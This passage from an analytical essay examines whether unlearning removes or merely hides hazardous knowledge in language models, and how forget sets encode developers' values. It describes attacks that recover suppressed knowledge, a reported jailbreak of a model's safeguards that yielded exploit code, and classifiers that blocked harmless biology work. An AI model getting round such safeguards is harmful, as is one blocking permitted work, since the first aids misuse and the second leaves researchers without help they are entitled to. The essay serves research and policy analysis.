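Translated questions had much less effect. Gupta and colleagues asked the four models the 40 questions in seven other languages, without trying to trick them, and counted only 33 leaks in 1,116 responses, or about 3%. This test used a different measure, based on shared words, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had no leaks. The shared-word measure could also miss a correct answer written in a different script from the reference.

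A larger difficulty is that the results may not fully apply to hazardous knowledge. The model had learned about the invented authors in a short period of extra training, while a commercial model's training data includes virology in many forms throughout. That might make virology harder to remove, but this experiment can't establish it. The model was also small, and there were only two authors to forget. RMU may have been at a particular disadvantage because its developers designed it to separate a whole field of science from ordinary text, and here it had to separate two authors from 198 very similar ones.

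### Methods built to resist recovery

Supporters of unlearning can answer that these experiments mostly exposed failures in methods not designed to survive an attack. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, agree that existing techniques consistently fail to remove dangerous knowledge, but they think the solution is to be much more selective about what unlearning changes.

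Their method depends on how training changes a layer of a network. The layer multiplies a list of activations, x, by a grid of weights, W. The change that training makes to the weights is proportional to

g · xᵀ

where g is a list of numbers measuring how the loss responds to each of the layer's outputs, and xᵀ is x written as a row. A large number in x therefore produces a large change in the weights that multiply it.

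Suppose the input x has only two numbers, and for a dangerous fact they are (10, 1). The 10 reflects something common to almost all text, such as being an English sentence, and the 1 is specific to the fact. Ordinary unlearning would change the weights for the common feature ten times as much as those for the specific one. Sondej and Yang identify the common part using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and remove it before calculating the update. The input becomes (0, 1), so the weights for the common feature stay as they were. Sondej and Yang treat g the same way.

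Changing only what is specific to the dangerous fact reduces side effects, and it could also make the unlearning last longer. If a method mainly damages the model's general processing, training on almost any text will repair that processing, and the fact may come back with it. That would explain why training on Wikipedia text was enough to undo Circuit Breakers. If the change is confined to the fact, ordinary text does not train the model to reverse it. Sondej and Yang report that their method robustly unlearned WMDP facts in Llama-3.1-8B without disrupting general performance.

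Attacks also undid less of the unlearning done by REPO and REX, both from 2026, than by older methods in the same tests. But REPO targeted abusive language rather than dangerous knowledge, and an attacker with only the public version of a REX model could still recover more than half of the biology score that unlearning had removed. That would be a large share to recover if the removed knowledge were a weapons recipe.

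TAR's developers designed it to withstand further training, but Shone and Dunlap found that it worked by suppressing answers near the model's output. A method can resist one kind of attack and still leave knowledge in the model that another kind could recover, so the strength of a robustness claim depends on the range of attacks tested.

Critics can also overstate how much knowledge their attacks recover. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that training on unrelated material raised WMDP scores for five of the six unlearning methods it covers. For one of the five, general knowledge scores also rose, so the model may simply have become more capable. On closer examination, only 40% to 47% of the recovered answers seemed genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or text that made little sense.

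This weakens the evidence from multiple-choice scores, including some of the figures critics rely on. It does not show that the methods remove knowledge, because even a 40% share of genuine answers would be far too high if they did.

### Where hiding the knowledge still helps

Another reply is that hidden knowledge may be safe enough. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, users can't change its neurons, and they can't train it unless the company sells that service. The results from Deeb and Roger and from Shone and Dunlap then apply to a thief or an employee, not to an ordinary customer. The hidden knowledge also doesn't help someone who asks a hazardous question out of curiosity and gives up after a useless answer.

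Gupta and colleagues' results are more troubling for this argument because their attacker only sent messages. A company could notice a user who kept revising the same question and close the account, but rephrasing a question is not unusual. RMU did better in its developers' own jailbreak test, but that test used only two questions. How well suppression deters casual misuse seems to depend a good deal on the method and the subject.

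A company could also combine suppression with classifiers, so that an attacker would have to defeat both. If one request in a hundred got past the classifier, one in ten got past the unlearning, and the two failures were independent, one request in a thousand would succeed. But the failures may not be independent, because a classifier has to detect the subject of a request, and so did the unlearning in the models with a trigger-like mechanism, which worked only when the model detected cybersecurity text. A request that disguises its subject well enough to get past one defence might also get past the other.

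This defence of suppression does not extend to open-weight models, which anyone can run without the classifier.

### A test that would settle it

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* finds no standard evaluation that reliably distinguishes hidden knowledge from lost knowledge. Existing benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, but a real attacker who knew the developer's unlearning method could adapt to it. The survey also finds no standard benchmark that tests models against adaptive attackers with full access to the weights.

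A convincing test would need to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. Researchers could train two models in the same way, except that one's data would include many harmless invented facts, scattered through ordinary text from the start of training. As in Deeb and Roger's experiment, none of these facts should help anyone guess another. The researchers would then apply unlearning to the model that had learned the facts, and give both models to attackers who knew the unlearning method and could question, inspect and train them.

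If the unlearned model did better than its twin on facts that the attackers had not supplied, the knowledge must have been hidden. Lucky guesses could not explain the difference, because the twin would make them too. If the two models did equally well under every attack, there would be good reason to think the knowledge was gone, though someone might later invent an attack that recovers it.

For real hazardous knowledge, where facts are connected, researchers could compare how much training each model needs to reach the same score:

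R = tokens the unlearned model needs ÷ tokens the model that never learned the subject needs

An R close to 1 would suggest that the knowledge was removed, and an R close to 0 that it was still there. Two studies from the previous section allow a rough calculation for RMU. Shilov and colleagues' figures for biology, with the strict filter as the comparison, give 13 million ÷ 92 million, or about 0.14. Rathi and Radford's figures for medicine, with document filtering as the comparison, give about 0.67. These values differ enough that researchers would have to measure R separately for each subject and model. They would also have to check whether the recovered answers were genuine and whether the model could use them in a long, open-ended task.

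Training a twin of a leading commercial model would be extremely expensive. A developer could get some evidence for less money by planting the invented facts among its virology texts before training, applying unlearning to the whole subject, and then inviting attackers to recover the facts. If the attackers succeeded, the real virology would probably have survived too.

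## How the choice of forget set carries the trainer's values

Even a method that removed knowledge completely would remove only what someone had put in the forget set and whatever resembled it. To build that set, a developer has to pick a harm, find documents that represent it and get someone to label them. The developer also chooses a retain set and a test, and decides how much useful knowledge the model can lose. The mathematics of unlearning doesn't determine any of these choices, and people with different values or jobs would make them differently.

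### The choices behind WMDP

WMDP is a good example because Li and colleagues published much of their reasoning along with the questions. Many of these researchers worked at American universities or at organisations such as the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the data company Scale AI.

After deciding to cover biological, chemical and cyber weapons, they focused the biology portion on diseases that spread from person to person, such as smallpox and influenza, because they expected most of the new risk to come from advances in engineering such viruses. They included some material on anthrax, which is deadly but doesn't spread this way. An agency that had dealt with anthrax sent through the mail might have set different priorities.

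Li and colleagues then divided the danger into topics. One topic, viral vectors, accounts for 228 of the 1,273 biology questions. Viral vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. Li and colleagues acknowledged that this research has significant benefits for treatments such as gene therapy, but thought that giving the public wide access to it was "unlikely to provide significant value and could be actively harmful". Someone with an inherited disease might have weighed the benefits differently.

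The researchers mostly left out defensive knowledge, such as biosafety procedures, so that unlearning would not remove it. They set aside the most sensitive questions and then had lawyers check the rest against US export controls, so American law helped determine what the benchmark contains.

The biology forget set consisted of the papers from PubMed, a public database of medical research, that were sources for the questions. Researchers with peaceful aims read these papers.

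For cybersecurity, the researchers searched the software site GitHub. Some search terms, such as "data exfiltration" and "evading detection", suggest an attack, but others, such as "fuzzing tutorial" and "dynamic analysis", describe techniques that programmers also use to find faults in their own software. The researchers then had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, rate each passage from 0 to 10 for how much technical detail it gave about hacking, and kept only those that scored 9 or more. They told it to give low ratings to textbooks and other resources that lacked enough detail to carry out an attack. The selection therefore depended on how Mixtral applied their instructions to each passage. A cut-off of 7 would have produced a larger forget set, probably with more material that defenders rely on.

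### What the retain set did not protect

Li and colleagues also prepared two specialised retain sets, one of general biology papers and one of texts on subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development, but used Wikipedia articles instead. RMU, their unlearning method, worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set, because a model trained on similar texts could relearn some of what it was supposed to lose.

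That choice protected general knowledge but did little for the harmless subjects closest to the forget set. These are the models' scores on four subjects from the general knowledge test MMLU before and after unlearning, in per cent:

| Model | College biology | Virology | College computer science | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 68.1 → 63.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 50.0 → 49.0 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
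| Yi-34B | 88.9 → 84.0 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82.6 → 81.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 64.0 → 67.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

Guessing gives 25%, so two of the three models did no better than chance on virology. Li and colleagues describe the lost material as introductory and say that RMU "unlearns too much". A nursing student would notice the loss, but it barely changes the overall MMLU score. The test covers 57 subjects, and if each counted equally, Zephyr's fall of 26.5 points in virology would lower the average by less than half a point. A developer who reports only the average has in effect decided that virology matters no more than any of the other 56 subjects.

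These scores don't show whether the loss was worth it. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of the forget set because they weren't sure it would be, and another team could have looked at the same scores and left out virology too.

The test of success is also a choice. The WMDP questions come from the same papers as the biology forget set, so a low score means that the model no longer shows the knowledge the benchmark's creators considered dangerous. The score doesn't measure dangers they overlooked. *Challenging Forgets* (2024), a study of image models, found that an unlearning method's measured success can vary greatly with the examples chosen for removal, so it proposed finding the hardest forget sets and testing methods on those. A developer who chooses both the method and the forget set can make the method look better by picking easy examples, perhaps without meaning to.

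Decisions like these can last for years, because assembling a new forget set takes experts a lot of time. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* still used the WMDP texts as its forget set and Wikipedia articles as its retain set. Researchers who reuse these texts, as O'Brien and colleagues did for their data filter, can compare their results with earlier ones, but they also adopt a small group's 2024 judgement about gene therapy.

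### Three reviewers and 1,000 documents

People can agree on who would find each document useful and still build different forget sets. Suppose a developer has 1,000 documents about viruses. Three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, agree on which ones would help an attacker and which ones vaccine researchers need, including some that belong to both groups.

| Kind of document | Number | Would help an attacker | Vaccine researchers need |
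|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for making a virus more contagious | 40 | 32 | 5 |
| Methods for rebuilding viruses in a laboratory | 160 | 32 | 80 |
| Studies of which mutations affect spread | 200 | 10 | 115 |
| General virology | 600 | 6 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 80 | 500 |

The reviewers must judge each kind of document as a whole, since nobody could check every document in a real training set. Ana puts a kind of document in the forget set if more than 50% of its documents would help an attacker. Ben's threshold is 10%, and Chloe's is 2%.

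| Reviewer | Size of forget set | Dangerous documents covered | Useful documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 40% | 1% |
| Ben | 200 | 80% | 17% |
| Chloe | 400 | 92.5% | 40% |

Let w be the number of useful documents that someone would give up to remove one dangerous document. Moving from Ana's forget set to Ben's removes 32 more dangerous documents and 80 more useful ones, so it is worthwhile if w is greater than 2.5. Moving from Ben's to Chloe's removes 10 more dangerous documents and 115 more useful ones, so it is worthwhile if w is greater than 11.5. Moving from Chloe's to all 1,000 documents removes the last 6 dangerous documents and 300 more useful ones, so it is worthwhile if w is greater than 50.

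The reviewers cannot determine what w should be from the documents alone. Someone worried about a pandemic that could kill millions might defend a value far above 50, which would mean removing virology altogether. Someone who thinks attackers could find the same material in a library would choose a much lower value, because they would expect removing it from the model to prevent less harm.

Voting doesn't avoid the problem. If the developer includes whatever at least two reviewers want to remove, the forget set is the same as Ben's. If a colleague who shares Chloe's threshold replaces Ana, the same voting rule produces Chloe's set, and the share of useful documents lost rises from 17% to 40%. Whoever appoints the reviewers therefore has a lot of influence over what the model loses.

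The example is simpler than real unlearning, which also damages knowledge related to the documents in the forget set, as the virology scores showed.

### How much people disagree about what is unsafe

Real reviewers also disagree about the documents themselves. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) studied this with conversations in which testers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. In one part of the study, 104 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations. Most labelling projects use only three to five raters per conversation, which is too few to tell whether a disagreement reflects a real difference between groups.

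On one standard measure, Latino raters agreed with one another significantly more than members of other groups did. On two other measures, white raters agreed with one another most and multiracial raters least. A small panel drawn from one group can therefore give a misleading impression of consensus.

Aroyo and colleagues made some choices before anyone rated a conversation. Their questions covered harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political positions and breaches of company policy. Under the political question, engaging in a controversial topic or playing one down counted as a fault. They also excluded 19 of the original 123 raters for poor-quality work, and one of the warning signs was giving every conversation the same label. This is a sensible way to catch careless raters, but it would also exclude someone who sincerely believed that none of the conversations was unsafe.

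Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) compared safety ratings across countries in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets that gave both raters' demographics and where they came from. They grouped countries by answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. In six of the eight datasets, a rater's cultural background helped predict the safety ratings even after controlling for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

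Adding culture to the demographic details reduced the unexplained variation between raters by less than 5% on average, so people from the same culture still disagree a good deal. But culture made a big difference for some items, such as an online comment that called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting. None of the eight raters from countries with secular values and an emphasis on self-expression considered it harmful, while all five raters from countries with the same emphasis but more traditional values did.

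To count such items, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four cultural groups. For each group they estimated H, the probability that most of its members would call an item unsafe. They then calculated

S = H for one group × (1 − H) for each of the other groups

and called an item culturally sensitive if S was above 0.5 for exactly one group. For the comment about the Church, the two sets of votes give H = 0.98 and H = 0.002, so S is about 0.98 if no other group is involved. In most of the datasets, about 10% of items met the condition. In the part of DICES with raters from both the United States and India, 13.1% did.

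The 10% figure depends on a low threshold. If all three raters in one group call an item unsafe and only one of three in another group does, S is 0.64 and the item counts as sensitive. If one rater in the first group changes their mind, S falls to 0.47 and the item no longer counts. With a threshold of 0.7, the share of sensitive items drops to about 3%. Even so, a developer whose labellers all came from one part of the world would probably miss some abuse that people elsewhere would recognise at once, and so leave it out of the forget set.

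Some disagreement about safety comes from confusion over the task rather than from values. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) examined conflicting safety labels from AI annotators. Some conflicts seemed to arise because the prompt was unsafe but the response, which the annotators were supposed to judge, was safe. Others came from instructions that were vague about cases such as an answer that declined to give information but explained how to search for it. Clearer guidance could fix both problems, but it would not settle whether factual information about sexual behaviour is unsafe, which the study treats as a difference in values.

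Developers increasingly use language models as labellers, as Li and colleagues did with Mixtral. This saves money, but the models disagree too. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that several models gave fairly similar ratings to responses about violence. But in a category that included advice in regulated fields, Anthropic's Haiku called most responses unsafe while the other models did not. A forget set labelled by Haiku would therefore cover more of this advice. Saakyan and colleagues found that models could not reliably predict how people from different cultures would rate an item, although they helped somewhat in finding items that people should review.

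Most of this evidence concerns offensive language and chatbot conversations, and people may agree more about weapons. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, compared an AI judge's labels with those of human reviewers on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. Agreement was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.61 for political manipulation and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. This fits the idea that dangerous instructions are easier to recognise, though the differences aren't large. Even when people agree on which documents are dangerous, they still have to decide how many useful ones to lose, as Ana, Ben and Chloe found.

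### Bias compared with what?

Bias is especially hard to unlearn because a developer first has to say what an unbiased model would do. Aroyo and colleagues asked raters whether a conversation incited hatred against a person or group. By that definition, a model that calls every nurse "she" would have no bias to remove, because it doesn't incite hatred.

Suppose 90% of nurses in a country are women and a model writes "she" in 99 of 100 stories about a nurse. A developer who wants the model to reflect the workforce would aim for 90. One who doesn't want it to steer children towards particular jobs might aim for 50, and another might prefer stories that don't mention the nurse's sex. Each goal would need a different forget set, and a model that met one goal would fail to meet the others.

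The developer also has to decide which groups the forget set covers. *IndicSafe* has a category for discrimination by gender and caste. A forget set based on the racial groups in an American survey would probably contain little about caste, and a test based on the same groups would not reveal the omission.

In *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget*, Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi (2025) cite a company's account of reducing bias in Meta's Llama 4 as an example of how companies can be unclear about what their unlearning did. They want developers to state whether they removed information exactly, removed it imperfectly or only suppressed it, and to explain why they did not choose a stronger option.

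### Stable Diffusion and the artists

Aslam and colleagues also describe a case in which Stability AI removed explicit material but kept artists' work. Its image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 had learned from LAION-5B, a huge collection of web images that included a lot of explicit material and the work of artists who had not agreed to its use. The model could imitate some artists closely, and many of them demanded that the company take their work out of the training data.

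Stability AI retrained the model without explicit images for version 2.0 but kept the artists' work, as its founder, Emad Mostaque, confirmed at the time. The company later let artists mark their images for exclusion from version 3.0. Aslam and colleagues object that this makes artists responsible for protecting their own work.

Stability AI retrained the model without the unwanted material instead of using approximate unlearning. Aslam and colleagues treat this as a form of exact unlearning, though it could equally count as data filtering for a new model. Version 1.5 remained in circulation and could still produce what the company had tried to remove.

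Aslam and colleagues argue that the company could not call the artists' demand impossible, since it had just shown that it could retrain a model without a whole category of images. They suggest it may have kept the artists' work to maintain quality or please its users. However, while a program can estimate whether an image is explicit, finding every copy of every objecting artist's work is much harder, and a model might still learn a style from imitators. These difficulties might excuse an incomplete removal, but they don't explain why the company didn't attempt one in version 2.0.

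Even removing explicit images required choosing a cutoff. The dataset included a score for how likely each image was to be unsuitable for work, and Stability AI left out those with high scores. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers later found the 2.x models could still produce sexually explicit images.

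### DeepSeek's R1 and its two retrained versions

People argued about what a company should have removed from Stable Diffusion. In the case of R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, some people wanted to remove behavior that China's rules on AI content required. R1 often declined to discuss subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or repeated the official position on them.

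The American search company Perplexity released a retrained version the following month and called it R1 1776, after the year of American independence. By Perplexity's account, its experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and the company collected about 40,000 user questions on these topics and trained the model to answer them factually. In April 2025, Microsoft released its own version, MAI-DS-R1, which it also trained to respond on blocked topics, but it added examples of harmful requests that the model should decline.

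Both companies trained the model further on the answers they wanted, which replaced a tendency to refuse with a tendency to respond. This was not approximate unlearning, but Perplexity's list of topics worked much like a forget set because it defined the behaviour the company wanted to remove. Microsoft removed one set of restrictions and added another. It treated refusing to discuss Tiananmen Square as a fault and refusing to help with certain harmful requests as an improvement. Many people would agree with both decisions, but they are still judgements about when a model should refuse.

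The original and retrained versions can still differ in quality. Historians have extensive evidence about what happened in 1989, so people can check an answer's accuracy whatever they think of either government. Checking accuracy helps less with a question such as whether Taiwan should be independent, where someone has to decide which views the model should present and how much space to give each.

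A government could use the same method to censor a model, by writing evasive answers to the same questions on Perplexity's 300 topics and training the model to give them.

### When almost everyone agrees about the harm

Some forget sets might seem to involve no contested values, such as those that target child-abuse imagery, which hardly anyone defends.

The objection is strongest for images that the authorities have already identified. The creators of LAION-5B removed some illegal images by comparing their digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. A developer who does this follows an existing list and has little left to decide. But removing known images isn't enough because, as Creţu and colleagues point out, a model that can depict both children and adult sexual content may combine them.

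To prevent this, a developer has to remove at least one of the two, and both include much lawful material. Stability AI chose sexual content. Creţu and colleagues tested removing children, which they considered easier to define. Earlier researchers had filtered out people altogether, and their model could not produce any images of people.

A developer who decides to remove images of children has to define a child. Creţu and colleagues counted any image of someone under 18, even if it was a painting or digital art or showed only part of the body. The law on fictional depictions differs between countries, so a developer elsewhere might not have counted them. The definition was also hard to apply. People shown generated images did not always agree on whether they contained a child wearing glasses. The best of more than 20 automated detectors found 94% of the images of children, a rate that would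 leave millions undetected in the largest datasets.

Removing images of children changed the model in other ways. The mothers in its pictures looked older, and with one of the two datasets, playgrounds became harder to generate. A detector that wrongly flagged fewer images prevented some of these changes but caused others. The researchers also noticed, but did not measure, that more of the mothers wore head coverings. The people who agreed that the model should not produce abuse imagery had not been asked about these changes.

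So even here the forget set depends on someone's judgement, but the objection is right that this matters less for some targets than others. Almost everyone would give up some pictures of playgrounds to prevent child-abuse imagery, and a developer who removed slightly more or less could still defend the decision to most people. With virology, people agree about the danger but not about how much medical knowledge to give up. With bias and political speech, they often disagree about what the harm is.

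## The case for developers and experts deciding

The company that trains a model usually decides what to remove from it. The main argument for this is that the company knows the model, can correct it quickly and has to answer for what goes wrong. Others think specialists should decide in technical fields such as virology, so that what is removed doesn't depend on which company built the model.

### Knowing the model

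A developer can test a model with its safeguards off and compare it with others, so it may be better placed than an outsider to judge how serious a failure is. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls to both because Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, many found the same flaws and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code, so an attacker would have gained little from the bypass.

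Anthropic wanted the controls lifted, so its account is not neutral. But Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, reached a similar view. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report" (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Outsiders can still find faults that the developer misses, as Amazon did. Before the launch, Anthropic had also run a bug bounty, paying outsiders to break the safeguards. In over 1,000 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. But Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

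### Acting quickly

The export controls barred foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone at once. In less than three weeks, it had a more precise remedy, a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Biology took longer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this was deliberate, because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. Biologists therefore had their questions blocked so that other users could get the model sooner. Constantin reports that the blocking became a running joke, and some users' sessions stopped partway through a harmless task.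 Anthropic then rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, with advice from experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it.

That update cut biology blocks by about 85%. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that they fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Together, these reductions would leave about 15 biology blocks in August and 9 in November for every 100 at the June launch. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the two reductions separately. The company says the safeguards remain as robust as before.

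The classifier still blocks some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a "safety margin". The size of that margin depends on how many harmless questions the company is willing to block to catch a dangerous one. Ana, Ben and Chloe disagreed about the same tradeoff, but Anthropic could revise its decision within months, which would have been harder after unlearning.

The argument from speed does not extend to open-weight models once people have downloaded them.

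### The rules companies write

Companies set out their choices in documents such as usage policies and model specifications. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model, and the company can close the account of anyone who breaks it. A model specification describes how the model should behave. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, while Anthropic calls its document a constitution. OpenAI's has some rules that no customer can change and some defaults that a business building on the model can adjust, so a writing tool for novelists can allow violence that a school's tutoring tool does not.

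These documents give outsiders some idea of which behaviour a company wants to prevent. But they are written in general terms, so someone still has to turn a rule like "don't help with weapons" into a forget set.

A company's safety framework also sets capability thresholds. For example, the company commits to stronger safeguards before releasing a model that can give serious help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 was more capable in biology and chemistry than Mythos 5 but fell short of the next risk tier in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic therefore kept the same safeguards, which restrict access to research biology.

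Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to find excuses for releasing a model it has already paid to train. The threshold is a weaker check when the same company chooses the tests and interprets the results. On two long virology tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored above the level Anthropic considers notable, and Anthropic's own staff had to decide how much that mattered.

### Fewer restrictions for vetted users

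Trusted access lets a developer apply different limits to different people. Anthropic offers the Mythos version of its model through two programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets looser biology safeguards, while the other safeguards stay in place. Some customers outside the programmes can use a product that runs Mythos to scan their code for flaws, which gives them the findings but doesn't let them ask the model for an attack.

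OpenAI similarly restricts its biology model, GPT-Rosalind. In *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI requires organisations to do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit the model to approved users on secure systems. It offered the model only to US customers at first and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. In *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, which covers its general models, OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and show that the work fits their institution's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development and supervised teaching. Customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

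Trusted access lets a developer balance safety and usefulness differently for different users. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". Anthropic and OpenAI now vary the safeguards between users, and with removable modules like GRAM's they could also vary the knowledge in the model's weights.

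Vetting still excludes some people. A scientist without an institution would struggle to meet OpenAI's conditions, and only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. OpenAI can also suspend a customer's access "in its sole discretion", to protect its business as well as for safety reasons.

### Liability and commercial interest

A company that might have to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to be careful. But it can pass some of that risk on to customers. Under OpenAI's terms for biology research, a customer who breaks the rules must cover OpenAI's costs if someone else is harmed and makes a claim. OpenAI is still exposed if the customer followed the rules or can't pay. But a pandemic could cause far more damage than any AI company could pay for, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't give companies enough incentive to prevent a pandemic. Legal duties that apply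 before any harm occurs could provide some of the missing incentive.

A more direct objection is that developers have commercial interests. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that the company had its own laboratory. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it said its protein specialists had used the model to find strong drug design candidates for nine of 14 targets. Fable blocks professional drug development, so a pharmaceutical company that applies for Mythos may be asking a competitor for permission. There is no evidence that Anthropic has refused anyone for this reason. But in June the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted an announcement in which Anthropic described limits that users would not see and linked them to its ban on using Claude to develop competing models.

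Defenders of developer discretion can reply that commercial interest also encourages restraint, because a company linked to a disaster would lose customers. Anthropic did block almost all biology at the launch, although this annoyed paying users. But the pressure afterwards was uneven, because people complain when a model refuses a harmless question, while nobody complains about a dangerous answer until someone has used it. A company that relies on customer feedback will therefore tend to loosen its limits, even with good intentions.

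### When a few firms choose alike

Customers who dislike one company's choices can use another company's model. This argument is weaker if the companies make similar choices. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve their strongest biology capabilities for vetted organisations. George Liu, who enrolled in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme and applied to Anthropic's, describes the two as similar in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*. That is one user's impression, but a researcher rejected by one company may well be rejected by the other.

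Whether it is bad for companies to make similar removal decisions depends on what is being removed. Suppose five companies each have a 0.1 probability of leaving some dangerous knowledge in their models. If they decide independently, the probability that at least one leaves it in is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, and an attacker needs only one. If they all follow the same list, the probability is 0.1.

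Suppose each of five companies has a 50% chance of removing frank discussion of a disputed war. The chance that all five remove it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, if they decide independently, but 50% if they follow the same list. A common list is therefore much easier to defend for weapons than for politics.

### Sorting pathogen data by danger

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a list for biology, so that individual developers don't decide alone which data are too dangerous for training. Its scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL) according to what an AI model could learn from them.

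| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Unrestricted |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Managed and logged |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species or escape detection | Users with accredited identities |
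| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans contagious, severe or resistant to treatment | Approval for each use |
| BDL-4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data, and only checked results could leave. The weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay there. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records in a similar way, though not for training large AI models.

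An independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics would write the detailed rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover both private and publicly funded laboratories.

Bloomfield and colleagues want a neutral board because the US National Institutes of Health has often overseen research it also funds. A company that judges its own model has at least as strong a conflict of interest. They also criticise existing rules that require scientists to judge what outcome is "reasonably anticipated", because the phrase is so vague. But their own levels use the same phrase, so the board would have to replace it with specific virus families, types of data and quantities.

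The proposal covers data rather than models, but a developer could use its levels to define a forget set or a training filter. Restricting the data could also make removal last longer, since attackers need relevant material to train the knowledge back in. But the controls would apply only to newly created data, so they would not prevent the cheap retraining on existing viral sequences that Maiwald and colleagues tested.

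### Models that never saw the viruses

Some developers of biological models have already chosen data to exclude from training. Evo 2 learns from genomes much as a language model learns from text, and its developers left out the genomes of all viruses that infect eukaryotes. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the model then did poorly on tests of predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a model that generates proteins, also made it noticeably worse on tests involving viruses.

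Specialists can easily apply this line because biologists can usually tell what a virus infects. But it is broad enough to cover both viruses that attack crops and the adeno-associated viruses that doctors use to deliver gene therapies.

Further training also restored some of the missing ability. When researchers trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it became better at predicting the sequences of human viruses that were not in the new data, and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus could escape the immune system. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) also tests Evo 2's exclusion by checking whether the model can predict the effects of mutations and whether its internal activity contains information about how severe a virus is. An exclusion might pass one of these tests and fail another.

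Data controls are based on the assumption that a model needs data about dangerous viruses to become good at working with them. Anthropic's tests of Mythos-class models cast some doubt on this. The models had to predict how genetic changes in unpublished variants of an adeno-associated virus would affect the assembly of its outer shell. They did better than specialised protein models, despite not being explicitly trained for the task. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result doesn't show that a model could design a pandemic virus. But Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if models can generalise well from less specific data.

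### How wide to draw the line

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent misuse of AI in biology after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. They supported that general aim but did not endorse these five levels specifically. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with one of the proposal's authors, gives an estimate that the controls would affect only about 1% of biological data.

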